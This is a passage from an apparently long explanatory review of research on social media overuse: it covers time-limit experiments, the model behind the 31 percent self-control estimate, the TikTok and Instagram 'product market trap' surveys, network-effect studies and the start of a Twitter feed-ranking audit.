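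The participants were also unusually cooperative. The researchers showed advertisements to about 3.3 million people, of whom 26,101 clicked and 5,320 installed Phone Dashboard and completed the first questionnaire. After the first full survey, they removed nearly half of those who remained, mostly for failing checks such as promising to give their best answers and replying to text messages. These checks made the data more reliable but also selected people who do what researchers ask. Two-thirds of the final group had a college degree, compared with 30 percent of American adults, and their average age was 34, compared with 48. Adjusting for such differences increased the estimated role of self-control problems, but no adjustment can correct for participants' willingness to have their phone use recorded.

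The pandemic could have changed how people responded to the treatments, but the effect of the limits stayed fairly stable from May to July as restrictions and routines changed. The age of the experiment is a bigger concern, because short videos have become far more popular since 2020 and TikTok was not among the six apps. The effects were similar among participants under 30, but the experiment included nobody under 18.

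### When somebody else sets the limit

More recent experiments assigned people a limit instead of letting them choose one. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* (2026) describes four by Andrea Howard, a psychologist at Carleton University, and her students, forthcoming in *Clinical Psychological Science*. Howard's team was trying to replicate a 2018 experiment in which American undergraduates limited Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each a day and became less lonely.

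The first three experiments recruited 644 iPhone users under 30, who were spending nearly three hours a day on social media. The researchers asked a random group to cut this to about 30 minutes for three weeks and checked screenshots of their phones' usage records. Of the 346 people with a limit who provided follow-up data, 10 percent stayed under 30 minutes a day for at least one week. In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of those with a limit did not meet it on any of the 21 days, and only two people met it every day. The limits did not improve mental health compared with normal use in any of the four experiments.

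The results do not support the claim that social media is too addictive to resist, or that people are happy with their use. Howard's participants had not chosen the 30-minute target themselves, so exceeding it does not show a self-control problem. Meeting it would also have meant cutting their usual time by about five-sixths, whereas the limits people set for themselves in 2020 would have cut their use of the six apps by about a third. The 2020 participants had software that closed the app, and payments gave some of them a financial reason to stop. Howard's participants had neither, and the Association for Psychological Science quotes her as saying there is "no reason to expect" unmotivated young adults to cut back because someone asks them to.

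Because so few people complied, the experiments cannot show what a large reduction would do for mental health, and other evidence conflicts. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, 295 of 373 young adults chose to cut back for a week, and their symptoms of depression fell by about 25 percent. But as HealthDay's *One Week Less on Social Media Linked to Better Mental Health* points out, the researchers did not assign anyone at random, so the improvement might have happened anyway. Dolan (2026), in *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness in distressed individuals*, describes a study in which a one-hour daily limit reduced loneliness among young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. Petrova (2026), in *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, reports a review that found no average effect from giving up the platforms entirely.

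Averages may hide a difference between people who want to cut back and people who do not. In the 2020 experiment, the payments and limits improved survey answers two to three times as much among participants who had been most interested in restricting their use, and among those who had reported the most symptoms of addiction.

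## How the estimate of 31 percent is reached

Access to time limits cut participants' use of the six apps by 16 percent, but Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the time spent on them. The difference comes from an economic model in which habit roughly doubles the direct effect of temptation. The calculation uses five numbers from the experiment, and you can do it on a calculator.

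### The model in words

The model's first main part is temptation. In the moment, a person chooses as if each hour on the apps were worth γ dollars more than she had judged in advance. Her overuse is the extra time she spends on the apps as a result.

The second part is a habit stock, a running total of past use that fades with time. The model works in three-week periods, like the experiment, and updates the stock by a simple rule:

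next stock = ρ × (stock + use)

If ρ is 0.3, 100 minutes of use add 30 to the stock one period later and 9 the period after that. A larger stock in any period makes the apps more attractive in that period.

The person keeps using the apps until another minute is no longer worth it to her. Her daily use is therefore:

use = (taste + γ + ζ × stock − price) ÷ η

"Taste" covers everything else that draws her to the apps. The price is normally zero. The parameter ζ converts the habit stock into dollars, and η is the slope of her demand, the price per hour that would make her cut her daily use by an hour.

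Unlike in Becker and Murphy's model, the user in the main version of this model ignores how today's use will affect what she wants later, as participants largely did. A fuller version, which lets users pay a little attention to this effect, gives almost the same estimate.

### The calculation

While the payments lasted, participants gave up 55.9 minutes a day, or 0.932 hours, for $2.50 an hour. That gives the demand slope:

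η = 2.50 ÷ 0.932 = 2.68

The habit estimates come from what people did after the payments ended. The payment group used the apps 19.2 minutes a day less than the others in the first three weeks and 12.3 minutes less in the next three. The first of these is 0.343 of the original cut (19.2 ÷ 55.9), and the second is 0.641 of the first (12.3 ÷ 19.2). The effect faded more slowly in the second step because some of the missing stock had still not recovered, and lower use in the meantime had also added less to it. In the model's terms, the two ratios are ρ × λ and ρ × (1 + λ), where λ is how much an extra unit of habit stock raises use. Subtracting one from the other leaves habit decay:

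ρ = 0.641 − 0.343 = 0.298

λ = 0.343 ÷ 0.298 = 1.15

Allcott and colleagues report 0.299 for ρ because they used unrounded figures.

The estimate of temptation comes from the time limits. They cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, or 0.405 hours, in the first three weeks. If the limits removed all temptation, its strength is the price that would have caused the same cut:

γ = 2.68 × 0.405 = $1.09 an hour

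A tax of $1.09 an hour would therefore bring participants' use down to the level they would have chosen in advance. They seem to have foreseen about three-quarters of this temptation. The other $0.27 an hour corresponds to their underestimate of their own use, which was about 6 minutes a day.

The last step is to work out what happens in the long run, when use and the habit stock have both settled. The stock then equals ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), or 0.42, times daily use. Since each unit of stock adds 1.15 units of use, habit accounts for 0.42 × 1.15 = 0.49 of use, which leaves 0.51 for everything else. The long-run effect of temptation is:

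1.09 ÷ (2.68 × 0.51) = 0.80 hours, or 48 minutes a day

Participants spent 153 minutes a day on the six apps before the experiment, and 48 is 31 percent of that.

### Why habit doubles the effect

Suppose temptation makes someone spend one extra minute a day on the apps for three weeks. Because of habit, she will spend an extra 0.34 of a minute a day in the next three-week period, 0.22 in the one after, then 0.14, with each figure 64 percent of the one before. These later effects add up to 0.96 of a minute. Since temptation returns in every period, her long-run use includes the effect of the current temptation and the lasting effects of all the earlier ones. Each minute of direct effect therefore becomes 1.96 minutes, so a direct effect of 24.3 minutes a day becomes about 48.

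The calculation uses the same demand slope to convert the limits' effect into dollars and then back into minutes, so the slope cancels out. The 31 percent therefore does not depend on whether the $2.50 payment was a good measure of what people's time is worth. It depends on average use before the experiment and four measured changes in use, and it is very sensitive to the smallest change, 12.3 minutes. A change of 9 minutes would give a long-run effect of 40 minutes a day, and 15 minutes would give 62. Both 9 and 15 are well within the confidence interval for that measurement. Allcott and colleagues give an interval of 34 to 75 minutes for the final result, or roughly 22 to 49 percent of use.

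The paper's abstract describes the result as 31 percent of "social media use", which is slightly imprecise because web browsers made up 44 of the 153 minutes.

### Is the estimate conservative?

Allcott and colleagues call their main estimate conservative, largely because it assumes that the limits removed all temptation. But many participants snoozed the limits. After three weeks, people with limits still wanted to cut their phone use by 9.5 percent, compared with 15 percent for people without them. From this, they estimate that the limits may have removed only 38.5 percent of temptation. With that figure, the long-run effect of temptation rises to 123 minutes a day, and participants would spend only half an hour a day on all six apps if they had no self-control problems.

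That seems too high. In the first survey, participants wanted to cut their phone use by an average of 19 percent, or about an hour a day, including those who wanted no change. The limits they set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day. The main estimate of 48 minutes is much closer to these figures, though they also cover apps other than the six.

The researchers also estimated temptation from how much money people would give up to get the payment offer or the limits. Someone without a self-control problem would have valued the payment offer at about $39, but participants valued it at $64 on average. Other versions account for people switching to a laptop when a limit closed an app on their phone, or reweight the sample to look more like American adults. The table shows the results of all ten methods in the main version of the model.

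| How temptation was estimated | Temptation ($ per hour) | Long-run effect (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the limits (main estimate) | 1.09 | 47.5 |
| Value placed on the payment offer | 1.61 | 70.5 |
| Value placed on the limits | 1.41 | 61.5 |
| Effect of the limits, allowing for other devices | 1.31 | 57.4 |
| Value of the payment offer, allowing for other devices | 1.44 | 63.2 |
| Value of the limits, allowing for other devices | 2.09 | 91.3 |
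| Effect of the limits, if they removed 38.5 percent of temptation | 2.82 | 123 |
| Value of the limits, if they removed 38.5 percent of temptation | 0.98 | 42.7 |
| Effect of the limits, with temptation varying between people | 1.08 | 47.1 |
| Effect of the limits, sample reweighted | 1.00 | 52.2 |

Nine of these methods also work in the fuller version of the model, so there are 19 estimates in all, ranging from 43 to 127 minutes. Only three are lower than the main estimate.

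However, the first nine rows of the table all use the same habit calculation, in which each minute of direct effect becomes 1.96. They vary the strength of temptation but not this multiplier, so if habit does not double the effect, all nine estimates are too high. The model also takes the proportions the experiment measured after a 56-minute cut that lasted three weeks and applies them to a smaller cut that lasts indefinitely. If people do not respond to habit in proportion, the estimate could be too high or too low.

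The model also leaves out users' influence on one another. If someone's overuse gives her friends more posts to see and more reason to stay online, self-control problems raise total use by more than the model implies. In their 2026 summary of the experiment, Allcott and colleagues suggest that these effects may reinforce each other, since the friends then form stronger habits too.

### The limits did not have the effect the model predicts

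The biggest problem for the estimate is in the experiment's data. If limits remove temptation and habit works as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should grow as people's habit stock runs down. From an effect of 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks, the model implies an increase to about 33 minutes in the next three, then 38, then 41. The measured effect was 22 minutes in the second period and had fallen to 19 by the final week.

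Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest two explanations. One is that people may gradually lose the motivation to use the limits. The limits would then remove less temptation over time, and habit may still double the effect of whatever temptation there is. The other is that habits may respond differently to payments and to limits. For example, someone paid to put her phone down may find other things to do, while someone whose Facebook limit has run out may open a game and keep the habit of reaching for her phone. If so, the researchers should not have combined a habit effect measured with payments and a temptation effect measured with limits, and the right estimate may be much closer to the direct effect of 24 minutes, or 16 percent of use.

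The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right. The researchers observed the 16 percent when they gave people limits, but the other 15 points are a long-run prediction that was not confirmed in twelve weeks of limits. The 31 percent can reasonably be cited as an estimate of how much use self-control problems might cause, but it is much less certain than the experimental results behind it.

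### Most people are not average

People differ widely around the average of 48 minutes. Allcott and colleagues estimated these differences from how strict each person's limits were, assuming that people who set stricter limits face more temptation. By this measure, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 26 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Their 2026 summary gives 22 percent for the under-10-minute group and reports that 32 percent of participants overuse the apps by more than an hour.

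People who do not realise they overuse the apps set loose limits or none, so the group that appears to have almost no overuse probably includes some of them.

### Why habit does not count as a mistake

In the model, habit accounts for more use than temptation does. Removing habit alone would reduce use from 153 minutes a day to 78, removing temptation alone would reduce it to 105, and removing both would reduce it to 54. Allcott and colleagues leave the habit effect out of their estimate of self-control problems because a habit on its own is not necessarily a mistake.

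The 31 percent estimate also leaves out any mistakes caused by projection bias. Whether that bias led participants to use the apps too much depends on whether past use makes people better or worse off, which the experiment did not measure.

The model includes a term, φ, for this direct effect. A year of heavy Facebook use might leave someone with a wide circle of friends, or tired and distracted, regardless of what she does today. If she attends only to the present, she takes these effects of past use as given, so they do not influence her choice about the next hour. Allcott and colleagues therefore cannot infer the size or sign of φ from her behaviour, which is why they decline to calculate the full effect of self-control problems on well-being.

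### What the $19.2 billion figure means

They do offer a rough figure for the cost of overuse in dollars, which ignores habit entirely. It starts from the 24.3 minutes a day that the limits removed. The first of those minutes is almost worth having, so losing it costs or gains a person very little. By her own earlier judgement, the last is worth $1.09 an hour less than what she could otherwise do with the time. On average, the loss is half of that:

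0.405 hours × $1.09 ÷ 2 = $0.22 a day, or $4.62 over three weeks

The $4.62 is close to the $4.20 that participants would give up to keep the limits for three weeks. This is encouraging because the $4.20 came from their choices about money rather than from the change in their use. Multiplying $4.62 by the number of three-week periods in a year and by 240 million American social media users gives $19.2 billion a year. With the 254 million users assumed in the 2026 summary, the total is $20.3 billion.

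For scale, Allcott and colleagues note that Facebook's worldwide profit in 2020 was $29 billion. But the loss is only about $80 a year per user, and the estimate extrapolates from an unrepresentative sample. The dollar figure also depends on the demand slope, and the payments did not work quite like a constant price because about 13 percent of the payment group reached the $150 maximum and earned nothing more for cutting back further. The figure leaves out habit, so the true loss could be much larger or smaller. People who cut back for a year might find more peace of mind, or they might miss their friends.

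The estimate also does not mean that social media leaves Americans $19.2 billion worse off overall. The 2026 summary cites estimates that single platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus in the United States. Someone can lose $80 a year by staying online too late and still gain far more than that from the service.

### A later estimate from short videos

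*Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2025) estimates temptation from what American viewers paid to watch a drama on their phones. They bought tokens to unlock 80 one-minute episodes, and larger packages cost less per episode, so someone who expected to watch the whole series would save money by buying a large package at the start. Judging by their purchases, viewers who bought at least one package intended to watch for 28 minutes, but they watched for 51. About 45 percent of their viewing was therefore unplanned, compared with the 31 percent that Allcott and colleagues estimate for the six apps.

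People might also sensibly buy a small package first because they do not know whether they will like the series, but Bao's data fit this explanation poorly. After buying the smallest package, 69 percent of viewers bought more at the next opportunity, and this share hardly changed with the number of episodes they had already seen. Viewers who were simply trying out the series should have learned whether they liked it and switched to larger packages.

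Bao's model also separates temptation from habit, and it estimates that temptation lasts about 4.7 minutes on average. This would explain why short videos are hard to stop watching. Someone considering a two-hour film knows the urge will pass long before the end, but a one-minute clip ends before the urge fades, and another is ready to watch. In Bao's simulations of the drama, a compulsory ten-minute advertising break before each token purchase removed more than half of the loss from temptation.

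He then applied his estimates to TikTok and put the cost of self-control problems at $2.01 per hour of use. Around 170 million Americans used the app for an average of 58 minutes a day in 2023, or about 5 billion hours a month, so the loss comes to $10.2 billion a month. That is more than $120 billion a year for one app, over six times the loss that Allcott and colleagues estimate for all American social media users.

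Most of the gap comes from Bao's assumptions. He treats viewers as completely unaware that they will be tempted again, whereas the 2020 participants foresaw most of their temptation. He also applies the tastes of people who paid for a particular drama to everyone who uses a free app, and he leaves habit out of the TikTok calculation. His study is useful evidence that people spending their own money watch more than they planned, and it covers the short videos that the 2020 experiment mostly missed. But the gap between the two dollar figures is a good reason not to rely heavily on either.

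## Students who would pay to switch TikTok and Instagram off for everyone

Time limits do little for people in a product market trap, who use an app they wish nobody had. Bursztyn and colleagues tried to measure how many American college students are in one. They found that TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave the app on their own for four weeks, but would pay an average of $24 to have all participants at their university, including themselves, leave it.

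The paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in December 2025, but its data are from summer 2023. College Pulse, a company that runs student survey panels, recruited participants from 365 universities. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The final sample of more than 1,000 also includes students who did not use the app they were asked about and students who answered questions about maps apps.

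### Three prices for the same four weeks

Each user practised on a hypothetical question about Uber, then put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks in each of three situations.

Each student considered deactivating her account while everyone else at her university kept using theirs. The researchers offered her a random sum of up to $200, then a lower one if she accepted or a higher one if she refused, until they had narrowed her price to a $20 range. They recorded the middle of the range, so a student who would take $80 but not $60 was recorded as $70. They told students that one person from each university would actually be paid to deactivate. A computer would draw a random offer, as in the Facebook experiments described earlier, so her best strategy was to answer honestly. The researchers would check her profile and ask for screenshots of her app usage, so she couldn't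 take the money and open a second account.

*Leaving when others are paid to leave.* The researchers then described a larger study they would run if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at the university. They would offer every participant money to deactivate, and they expected about 90 percent to comply. The student said how much she would have to be paid to deactivate under those conditions.

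In the other version of the larger study, one randomly chosen student would decide for all the participants, including herself, whether to leave things as they were or switch off everyone's account. If she chose the switch-off, the researchers would pay each of the others the sum that person required, which was meant to stop her worrying about making them worse off. Students first made this choice with no money offered to them. The researchers then asked those who chose the switch-off whether they would still prefer it to keeping the accounts and receiving, say, $40. Students who "paid" for the switch-off did so by turning down money like this. Those who preferred to keep the accounts said how much money would change their minds.

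A student could have voted for the switch-off intending to keep scrolling while everyone else was away. To prevent this, the researchers said that if the deciding student came back early, the switch-off would end for everyone and she would get nothing.

| Average value of four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram | Maps apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Leaving when others are paid to leave | $39 | $37 | $41 |
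| Everyone leaving | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Share of users with a negative value for everyone leaving | 60% | 46% | 26% |

A negative value means users would give up money for the switch-off. The 60 and 46 percent are the shares who chose the switch-off when neither option came with money. They include people who would not give up $20 for it. The median TikTok user would have given up some amount under $20.

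The Instagram result is much weaker than the TikTok one. The median Instagram user wanted a small payment to accept the switch-off, and answers varied so widely that the average of −$6 cannot be distinguished from zero. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the spread that Bursztyn and colleagues report runs from about −$20 to +$7, compared with −$34 to −$14 for TikTok. These results suggest that TikTok users in the sample would pay to switch it off for everyone for a month, while Instagram users were about evenly split.

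People who did not use the apps disliked them more than users did. TikTok non-users would pay $65 on average to have the other students leave TikTok, and Instagram non-users would pay $39 to have them leave Instagram, though there were only 25 Instagram non-users. Some press accounts, including Donaldson's 2026 university news release *How do social media platforms trap users in networks*, give different figures for TikTok users, $59 and $28, from an earlier version of the research.

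### Two ways to measure what an app is worth

Bursztyn and colleagues write a person's well-being as u(x, X), where x is 1 if she uses the app and 0 if she doesn't, and X is the share of other people who use it. They set u(0, 0), her well-being when nobody uses the app, to zero. The apps are free, so the price term is zero.

Individual consumer surplus is the standard measure. It compares using the app with being the one person who doesn't:

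individual consumer surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

Product market surplus compares using the app with a world in which it does not exist:

product market surplus = u(1, X) − u(0, 0) = u(1, X)

Combining the two gives:

individual consumer surplus = product market surplus − u(0, X)

The last term, u(0, X), is the well-being of someone who stays off the app while others use it. Economists have usually assumed it is zero, which makes the two measures equal. If being left out is unpleasant, u(0, X) is negative, and the standard measure is too high by the size of that term because it includes the relief of not being left out as a benefit of the app.

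For TikTok, the average price of leaving alone was $55 and the average value of the switch-off was −$24:

55 = −24 − u(0, X), so u(0, X) = −79

Taken at face value, the figures imply that the average user would be $79 worse off as the only person off TikTok for four weeks than in a month when nobody had it. For Instagram, the difference is $53. Non-users provide a rough check, because they are already off the app while others use it. They would pay somewhat less to switch the apps off for everyone, $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, as one would expect if the people who most mind being left out have joined.

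The $79 depends on comparing two answers given on different scales. Students could put a negative value on the switch-off but not on leaving alone, since anyone glad to leave alone can do so for free. This could make the price of leaving alone look too high. To check how much this might matter, the researchers assumed that everyone who would leave alone without payment, 8 percent of TikTok users and 14 percent of Instagram users, valued the app at −$210. The average price of leaving alone was then still $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram, which reduces the cost of abstaining alone to $62 and $25.

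### How a rational user gets trapped

The averages for TikTok are enough to calculate a value for each of the four situations a user could be in. The numbers below assume that the student's whole social world is on her campus, which exaggerates how much the switch-off would remove.

| | Nobody else uses TikTok | Everyone else uses TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | $39 | −$24 |
| She does not | $0 | −$79 |

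Suppose she knows all four numbers and never scrolls longer than she planned. She is $55 better off using TikTok if everyone else uses it, and $39 better off using it if nobody else does. So she uses it either way, as does everyone like her, and they all end up at −$24 when they could have had zero. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Other people's use of TikTok makes her worse off whether or not she uses it herself. It lowers the value of using the app by $63 and the value of abstaining by $79, so it also makes joining more attractive. A pact to quit might not hold, because each member could gain $39 by going back while everyone else stayed off. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore doubt that helping users to coordinate would be enough to get them out of the trap.

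Oddly, students would value TikTok at $39 with their classmates gone and at −$24 with them there. The researchers suggest that some may like being among the few on campus who keep up with the latest trends, or may enjoy videos from the wider world but not the social side of the app. The $39 is also probably too high. The researchers randomly varied the opening offer, and raising it by $20 increased the final TikTok price by about $9, so students were partly anchoring on the first number they saw. Among the users for whom the researchers could correct this, the average fell from $50 to $32. The temptation to break a pact may therefore be weaker than the table implies.

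Sixty percent of TikTok users preferred that the app be switched off for everyone, and 8 percent would have left on their own without being paid. So at least 52 percent were in the trap, meaning they wanted money to leave on their own but preferred that everyone left. The same subtraction gives at least 32 percent for Instagram.

### The comparison with maps

Students might say yes to switching off any popular app, because they dislike large technology companies or are tired of seeing people on their phones. To test this, the researchers randomly assigned some of the students in the Instagram survey to answer the same questions about Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze. These students wanted to be paid $49 to give up maps alone and still wanted $17 if everyone gave them up, so the questions do not automatically produce negative values. When asked directly, 5 percent said they would prefer to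 live in a world without maps apps, compared with 57 percent of Instagram users who said the same about Instagram.

The value of maps was $32 lower when everyone left than when one person left alone, even though hardly anyone feels left out for not having Google Maps. Instagram's value fell by $53. The $21 difference is statistically significant and is the more cautious estimate of the effect specific to social media. If the $32 drop comes from the method and would apply to any app, adding it back to the values when everyone leaves gives about +$26 for Instagram and +$8 for TikTok.

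Whether to add the $32 back depends on what caused the drop. If students would really like a campus with fewer people staring at their phones, that preference is part of how they value the app's existence, and the estimate needs no correction. If the drop comes from careless answers on a scale that suddenly extended to −$200, the $32 should be added back. Carelessness seems to have played some part, since 26 percent chose to switch off maps for everyone but only 5 percent would prefer a world without them. The experiment gives good evidence that the standard measure overstates what social media is worth to these students, and weaker evidence that the true value is below zero.

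When asked directly, only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, although 60 percent chose the switch-off. Even the users who wanted TikTok to exist would have given up an average of $15 for four weeks without it on campus. They may like a month's break that everyone takes together without wanting the app abolished. If so, the 60 percent overstates how many wish TikTok did not exist. For Instagram, more users said they would prefer a world without it (57 percent) than chose the switch-off (46 percent).

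Students who said they preferred a world without the app also valued it much less in the money questions, so neither set of answers is random. For Instagram, the average value was −$21 for those users and +$13 for the rest.

### Why they stay

The researchers asked users who preferred a world without their app why they still used it, then sorted each written answer into one or more themes. Fear of missing out, including feeling left out or out of the loop, came up in 76 percent of the Instagram answers and 40 percent of the TikTok ones. For TikTok, 33 percent mentioned addiction and 31 percent entertainment, compared with 11 and 21 percent for Instagram. Many TikTok users who would prefer a world without it therefore seem to have the self-control problems that the 2020 experiment measured, perhaps as well as being trapped by other people's use of the app.

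Answers to another question fit the theory less well. When asked how they would feel if they alone deactivated and everyone else stayed, 35 percent of users who preferred a world without TikTok expressed a fear of missing out, but 33 percent said they would not much mind and 17 percent expected to benefit. The Instagram figures were almost the same. Instagram users who wanted it gone were also no more likely to express this fear (38 percent) than those who wanted to keep it (41 percent). People who would not mind being the only one to leave should not need $50 to do it, though some may have wanted money for the trouble of deactivating and sending screenshots, which the prices include.

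When the researchers asked users to rank three outcomes, the most popular first choice was for everyone to deactivate, picked by 40 percent of TikTok users and 49 percent of Instagram users. Another 33 percent of TikTok users put "only I deactivate" first, although only 8 percent would have done so without being paid. Since these users could already quit on their own, either their answers overstated their wish to quit, or something other than their classmates was keeping them on the app.

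Students don't seem to have chosen the switch-off for other people's good. Fewer than 1 percent of the answers about leaving by themselves mentioned benefits to others, though that question didn't prompt them to think about anyone else.

### Would the switch-off have happened?

The larger study never took place. It needed two-thirds of the undergraduates at a university, but College Pulse's panel included an average of 7 percent at the universities in the sample, and none reached two-thirds. The researchers say that their wording may have come close to deception, and that they saw no other practical way to attach money to the question. According to the trial's registration, a lottery did select some students to leave the platforms on their own and be paid for it, so only the price of leaving alone had consequences.

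The reliability of the answers depends on whether students believed the larger study would happen. On average, those in the Instagram and maps surveys put the chance of recruiting enough people at about 45 percent, which is surprisingly high. The TikTok survey, where the result was strongest, did not include this question. Among Instagram users, those who gave the switch-off an above-median chance valued it at −$19, while those who gave it a below-median chance valued it at +$4. Bursztyn and colleagues take this as a sign that a fully credible offer would have produced more negative values. Another possible explanation is that people who want something to happen think it more likely.

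Even a student who believed the study was real had little at stake. At a college of 5,000, two-thirds participation means about 3,300 students. With a 45 percent chance of the study going ahead, an even chance that the researchers would choose the version in which one student's answer decides, and a 1 in 3,300 chance of being that student, her answer had roughly a 1 in 15,000 chance of deciding the outcome. The researchers cite earlier work in which the size of the stakes often made little difference to people's choices. That eases the worry that students answered carelessly, but it doesn't rule out that, with so little at stake, some used their answers to express disapproval of TikTok.

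### Who took part

Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to join a study that might require them to deactivate their accounts. Those who declined often cited privacy, because participants had to share their account names. But 32 percent of the TikTok users and 41 percent of the Instagram users who declined cited missing out, and those who cited missing out presumably included many of the people who value the apps most. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39 percent would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 percent for all Instagram users invited.

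The researchers then removed people who failed attention checks or twice rejected a summary of their answers. Including these people does not change the main results. About 72 percent of the users in the final sample were women, and the average age was 21. The experiment does not show what 15-year-olds or 50-year-olds would choose. In their 2026 brief, Bursztyn and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of young adults wished that several widely used platforms had never been invented.

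The switch-off would also have lasted only four weeks, and a student might give up $24 for a month's experiment but not for a permanent change. On the other hand, it would have covered only participating students at one university, and removing the app from everyone she knows, including friends at home and at other colleges, might be worth more to her. The surveys also took place in the summer holidays, when students saw less of each other in person. Bursztyn and colleagues think this may have made social media more valuable to them than it would be in term time.

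### When everyone leaves one app

In January 2025, American TikTok users faced a real prospect of losing the app together. A law was due to ban TikTok on January 19 unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the app went dark for about 14 hours before President Trump postponed enforcement. Less than two weeks before the deadline, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, surveyed 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27. They asked each participant how much money they would need to give up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat for four weeks if TikTok stayed, if only that participant had to leave TikTok, and if the ban took effect. Participants put the chance of a ban at 46 percent, almost exactly the probability implied by a betting market.

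People valued Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat more when everyone was losing TikTok than when only they were. The share who valued the app more exceeded the share who valued it less by 25 percentage points for Instagram, 16 for YouTube and 15.5 for Snapchat. When people lost TikTok individually, how much they valued Snapchat did not change on average. In a follow-up survey, most people said that friends moving to the app would matter most for Snapchat, while video creators moving there would matter most for YouTube.

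This supports, with a more believable scenario, the 2023 experiment's basic premise that an app's value to someone depends on whether others leave with her. But participants were not asked whether they wanted TikTok gone. Many also expected a ban to make them more afraid of missing out on the remaining apps. This complicates the idea of escaping the trap, because switching off one app may simply move the pressure to another.

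A two-week challenge at the University of Chicago in autumn 2024 gave similar evidence. About 11 percent of the undergraduates signed up to limit their combined use of Instagram and TikTok to an hour a day, and could see which of their friends had joined. The 106 participants with usable data cut their use of the two apps by 32 minutes a day and added 27 minutes on other social apps, such as YouTube and Snapchat. They moved 86 percent of the time they saved to other social apps, compared with 9 to 41 percent in earlier studies where people left an app individually.

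The comparison is weak because there was no control group, seven-eighths of those who signed up are missing from the analysis, and total screen time rose by 13 minutes a day, which suggests something else was increasing phone use during those weeks. The paper discloses that NOMO, a company Bursztyn founded and runs, organised the challenge, and that both he and Gentzkow own shares in it.

### How much of an app's value comes from friends

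Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) measured the value of other people more directly in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*. They surveyed 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate for a month, and had some of them rank eight of their connections by value. The average user valued the platforms at between $78 a month (X) and $101 (Facebook). In the paper's June 2026 revision, users' direct connections accounted for between 8 percent (X) and 24 percent (Facebook) of that value. An earlier version had put the range at 20 to 34 percent.

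Those shares are close to the 29 and 21 percent drops in what students asked to be paid to leave TikTok and Instagram when their classmates were also paid to leave, though the two studies removed different people. They suggest that most of what users would miss is not contact with particular friends. However, Aral and colleagues measured individual consumer surplus, the payment a person wants for leaving a platform while everyone else stays. Their estimate that each platform is worth between $53 billion and $215 billion a year to Americans therefore includes whatever people would pay to avoid being left out, a problem that the platform itself creates. If the students' answers held for the whole country, that amount would make up much of the total.

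### Why a small tax might not help

*Bad Networks*, a paper in the *Journal of Public Economics* by the economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton, models how such a platform grows. In the model, as described in UNSW BusinessThink's *Why social media platforms thrive (despite making users worse off)*, "instigators" such as popular students or influencers join early because they gain status. Their presence makes staying away worse, which pulls in "resistors" who dislike the platform. This is more likely when the platform makes people care how they compare with others, for example by displaying likes and follower counts. Fiercer competition can enlarge the network while leaving its users worse off, so the company may profit from encouraging it. The paper is a mathematical model and cites the survey of students as support, so it is not independent evidence that traps exist.

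The model helps explain why the usual economic remedy could fail. When one person's choice harms others, economists often recommend a tax equal to the harm. Using the TikTok averages from earlier, suppose every student is identical and the government charges $45 for four weeks of use. If everyone else is on TikTok, using it is worth $55 more than abstaining, so each student pays the tax and stays. If nobody else is on it, using it is worth only $39 more, so nobody joins. Either outcome can last, so a campus that starts with everyone on the app will stay there unless the tax exceeds $55. Akerlof and colleagues conclude that a very high tax or an outright ban may be needed once a harmful network is established.

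In their brief, Bursztyn and colleagues favour regulating features that make life worse for non-users. Their paper on the student experiment gives the example of iPhones showing messages from Android users in green bubbles, which mark the sender as someone without an iPhone. This might sell more iPhones without making them any better.

People can also be trapped in how they use a platform. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026), another theoretical paper, describes users who post a more popular opinion than the one they hold. On heated topics, this can leave some of them worse off than if everyone had posted honestly, so leaving the platform together is not the only change that would help them.

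Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment. As of May 2026, an index of works citing Bursztyn and colleagues included no work whose title indicated a replication. The most useful repeat would tie the money to a switch-off that actually happens, perhaps in a school or small college where two-thirds of the students could realistically take part.

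## What Twitter and X rank highly and what users say they value

The experiments with payments, time limits and campus-wide switch-offs treated each app as a single product that people use more or less of. But someone could spend as long on X as she intended, be glad that it exists, and still think much of her feed is rubbish. Researchers have studied this complaint most closely on Twitter, which became X in July 2023. Users there can switch from the ranked feed to a chronological one, so researchers can compare the two.

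### Two feeds for the same person

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's ranking algorithm from outside the company in February 2023. They paid 806 American adults to install a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. More than half took part more than once, so the study covers 1,730 pairs of feeds.

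The chronological feed helps account for users' own choices of whom to follow. A user's ranked feed may be full of angry tweets because the algorithm picked them out or because she follows angry people. The chronological feed shows her the newest tweets from the accounts she follows, without predicting her engagement. If the ranked feed is angrier than that, her choice of accounts can't explain the difference.

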